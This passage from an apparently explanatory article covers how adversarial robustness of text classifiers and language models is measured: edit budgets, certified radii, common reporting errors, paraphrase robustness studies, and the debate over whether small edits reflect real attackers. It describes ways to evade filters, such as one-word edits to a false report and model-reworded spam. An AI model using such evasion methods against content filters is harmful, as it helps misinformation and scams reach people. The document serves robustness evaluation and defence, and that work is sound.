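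Reducing the whole curve to one number, such as the area under it, still requires choosing a maximum budget, and that choice can change which model ranks higher. With whole edits, adding up the accuracies from k = 0 to k = 5 gives the average number of edits needed to break the model, if prompts that survive five edits count as six. Model Q scores higher than model P on this measure, 4.63 to 3.79, but P scores higher if the sum stops at k = 2, 2.69 to 2.54.

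Scionis and colleagues stop measuring at the perturbation size where even the best available curve reaches zero. They build that curve by taking, for each image, the classifier that required the largest change to fool. They score each classifier by dividing the area under its curve by the area under the best curve, so adding a classifier to the comparison can change every score.

For text, such a curve could run far past the point where edits to a prompt change the request, and a model would then score higher for ignoring real changes. Summing only up to the budget from the relabelling procedure avoids this. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use, because the area doesn't show whether a model is better against small changes or large ones.

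### Errors and how to spot them

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Picking the budget after seeing the results | one budget, with no reason and no curve |
| Averaging over mixed lengths | one figure for short messages and long articles |
| Comparing radii across different distances | a single "radius" column for methods that allow different edits |
| Reading an average radius as a guarantee for each prompt | a radius such as 2.3, with no distribution |
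| Reading a failed attack as a proof | "secure" or "no such prompt exists", supported only by attack results |

The developer of model P could report results at two edits and the developer of model Q at five, and both could truthfully claim to have the better model. Fixing the budget before the test prevents this, and so does publishing the curve. If the budget differs between data sets without explanation, or falls just before a steep drop in the curve, readers have reason to ask for results at other budgets.

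The 92% could be an average of 95% on 800 long articles and 80% on 200 short messages. A buyer who handles only short messages should expect about 80%. Grouping the results by length would show this difference and whether five edits change a third of a typical prompt or a hundredth of it.

A certificate for five substitutions and a certificate for three edits of any kind are hard to rank, because neither covers everything the other does. Their certified radii are 5 and 3 against an attacker who only substitutes, but 0 and 3 against one who can also insert and delete. A fair comparison uses the same attacker for both methods or counts the texts that each certificate covers.

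An average radius of 2 can mean that every prompt has a radius of 2, or that half have a radius of 4 and half have none. At two edits, the certificates cover every prompt in the first case and half in the second. The widely quoted average of 2.02 tokens for a GPT-4o detector is therefore not enough to work out what share of prompts is certified at two edits.

Researchers have repeatedly mistaken failed attacks for evidence of robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences for which three later papers found less robustness than originally reported. They suggest looking for "hardness inversion", where a model seems more robust against a stronger attacker. Suppose a text classifier scores 80% when the attacker can only substitute characters, and 85% when the attacker can also insert and delete them at the same budget. The second attacker can do everything the first can, so true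 robust accuracy against it can't be higher, and the wider search must have missed failures. Measured accuracy that rises when the budget increases from two edits to three is another sign of a poor search.

A robustness result also depends on the attack's code. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on image classifiers and scored each one by how close it came to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, a widely used attack called APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts. A tester who used the second library could mistake a fault in the attack for robustness in the model, so a report should name the implementation and its settings.

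### Paraphrases and translations

An edit budget covers texts that are spelled alike, so it leaves out most other ways of saying the same thing. The shop's customer who writes "do not cancel my order" could also have written "please keep my order". Both messages end in " my order", but turning "do not cancel" into "please keep" takes 11 character edits. The best alignment keeps only a space and an "e", deletes two characters and replaces the other nine.

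| Message | Character edits | Word edits | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| do cancel my order | 4 | 1 | CANCEL |
| please cancel my order | 6 | 2 | CANCEL |
| please keep my order | 11 | 3 | KEEP |
| no cancelen mi pedido (Spanish) | 12 | 5 | KEEP |

Two messages with the opposite meaning are closer to the original, in both characters and words, than the paraphrase and the translation are. Raising the budget to 11 would include the paraphrase, but also the reversals. The shop's rule that "not" must appear exactly once would exclude the reversals, but also the paraphrase, at any budget. A claim of invariance to paraphrases therefore needs a set chosen by meaning rather than by any distance on spelling.

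Models respond differently to paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) used RobustAlpaca, a benchmark of 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each, written by GPT-4 and checked by people. Llama 2-Chat 13B answered every version, and a reward model scored the answers on qualities such as helpfulness. For some requests, the best answer scored at least twice as high as the worst.

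That gap may overstate the effect of wording. If a model's answers vary between runs, asking the identical question 11 times also produces a best and a worst answer. Repeating the original request 11 times would show how much of the gap comes from chance. The gap may also understate the effect, because ten paraphrases are a small sample and a search could find a more harmful wording.

Fu and Barez also looked for a way to predict which paraphrases would do badly. They compared the model's internal representations of the texts and found that the worst paraphrase lay further from the original request than two paraphrases usually lie from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so even harmless ones might resemble each other more than they resemble the original. They also found that the quality of the answer tended to fall more when the worst paraphrase was further from the original.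 This result avoids that problem, but the correlation was only 0.36, too weak to set a budget that separates safe paraphrases from harmful ones.

They then trained models to cope with changes to these internal representations. The training makes each change as large as possible while keeping the model's loss on the desired answer nearly the same, then teaches the model to give that answer despite the change. To test this, they had another model compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. For the worst paraphrase of each request, the trained model's answers were preferred 0.5 to 4 percentage points more often than those of a model given ordinary fine-tuning. This is a modest improvement on a sample of paraphrases, and it doesn't guarantee anything about other wordings.

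### Do small edits matter if attackers can write freely?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that much research on small changes doesn't address a real security problem. They sort attackers by what they have to preserve. Some must keep the content of a particular item, some must deliver a certain message in any form, and some can submit anything. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could notice. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it subtly.

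Gilmer and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on handwritten digits. They tested the best defence then known against small changes to every pixel, which other researchers had failed to break within those limits. They changed only the background, by as much as they liked, so that people could still read the digit. The classifier failed every time. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

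An attacker's simplest option is to submit unedited inputs until the model makes a mistake, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. If models P and Q were scam filters that missed 5% and 12% of unedited scams, a scammer would need about 20 attempts on average to get past P and about 8 to get past Q. Q would be the worse choice against this attacker, despite its advantage at five edits.

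Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in a separate section. He thinks the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He also defends research on small changes as basic science that may later help with security.

Chen, Gao and colleagues made a similar case for text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022). They propose testing attacks on security tasks and judging them by real attackers' goals. They report that simple rules can easily achieve those goals. They also released a collection of security data sets called Advbench, which is separate from the AdvBench of harmful requests.

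The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) takes the opposite view. It concludes that a practical attack has to be unnoticeable and grammatical, because people and grammar checkers easily notice misspelled words and broken sentences. This argument holds only when an attacker's text has to get past a careful human reader.

Researchers still follow the convention despite the criticism. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still requires attacks to be imperceptible, and describes limits on the number of changed words as an early stand-in for human judgement. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that imperceptibility is hard to measure in text, and also uses a distance limit instead. *CERT-ED* responds to part of the criticism by including spam and unreliable news in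 its tests, as Chen, Gao and colleagues advised, but it keeps a small edit budget while conceding that attackers may make many edits.

Small edits are realistic when the attacker starts from a fixed text. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* describes someone spreading a false report of radioactive dust "approaching" after a fire at a Ukrainian power plant. A platform that has seen similar stories will probably block it, so the attacker changes "approaching" to "coming". This one-word edit leaves the message just as false. Gilmer and colleagues themselves praise earlier work on spammers who misspelled telltale words, because the researchers had identified a common attack and built a filter against it.

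The objection is therefore stronger against proofs than against attacks. If changing one word gets a false report past a filter, the failure matters even when attackers can write freely, because they can use that change too. A proof that no combination of five word edits works is much less reassuring, because the attacker can rewrite the whole message. The proof still helps if rewriting takes effort, for instance when someone is reposting thousands of copies of an old spam email. But language models have made rewriting easy. GPT-4 wrote all 1,000 paraphrases in RobustAlpaca, and a spammer could use a similar model to reword every copy.
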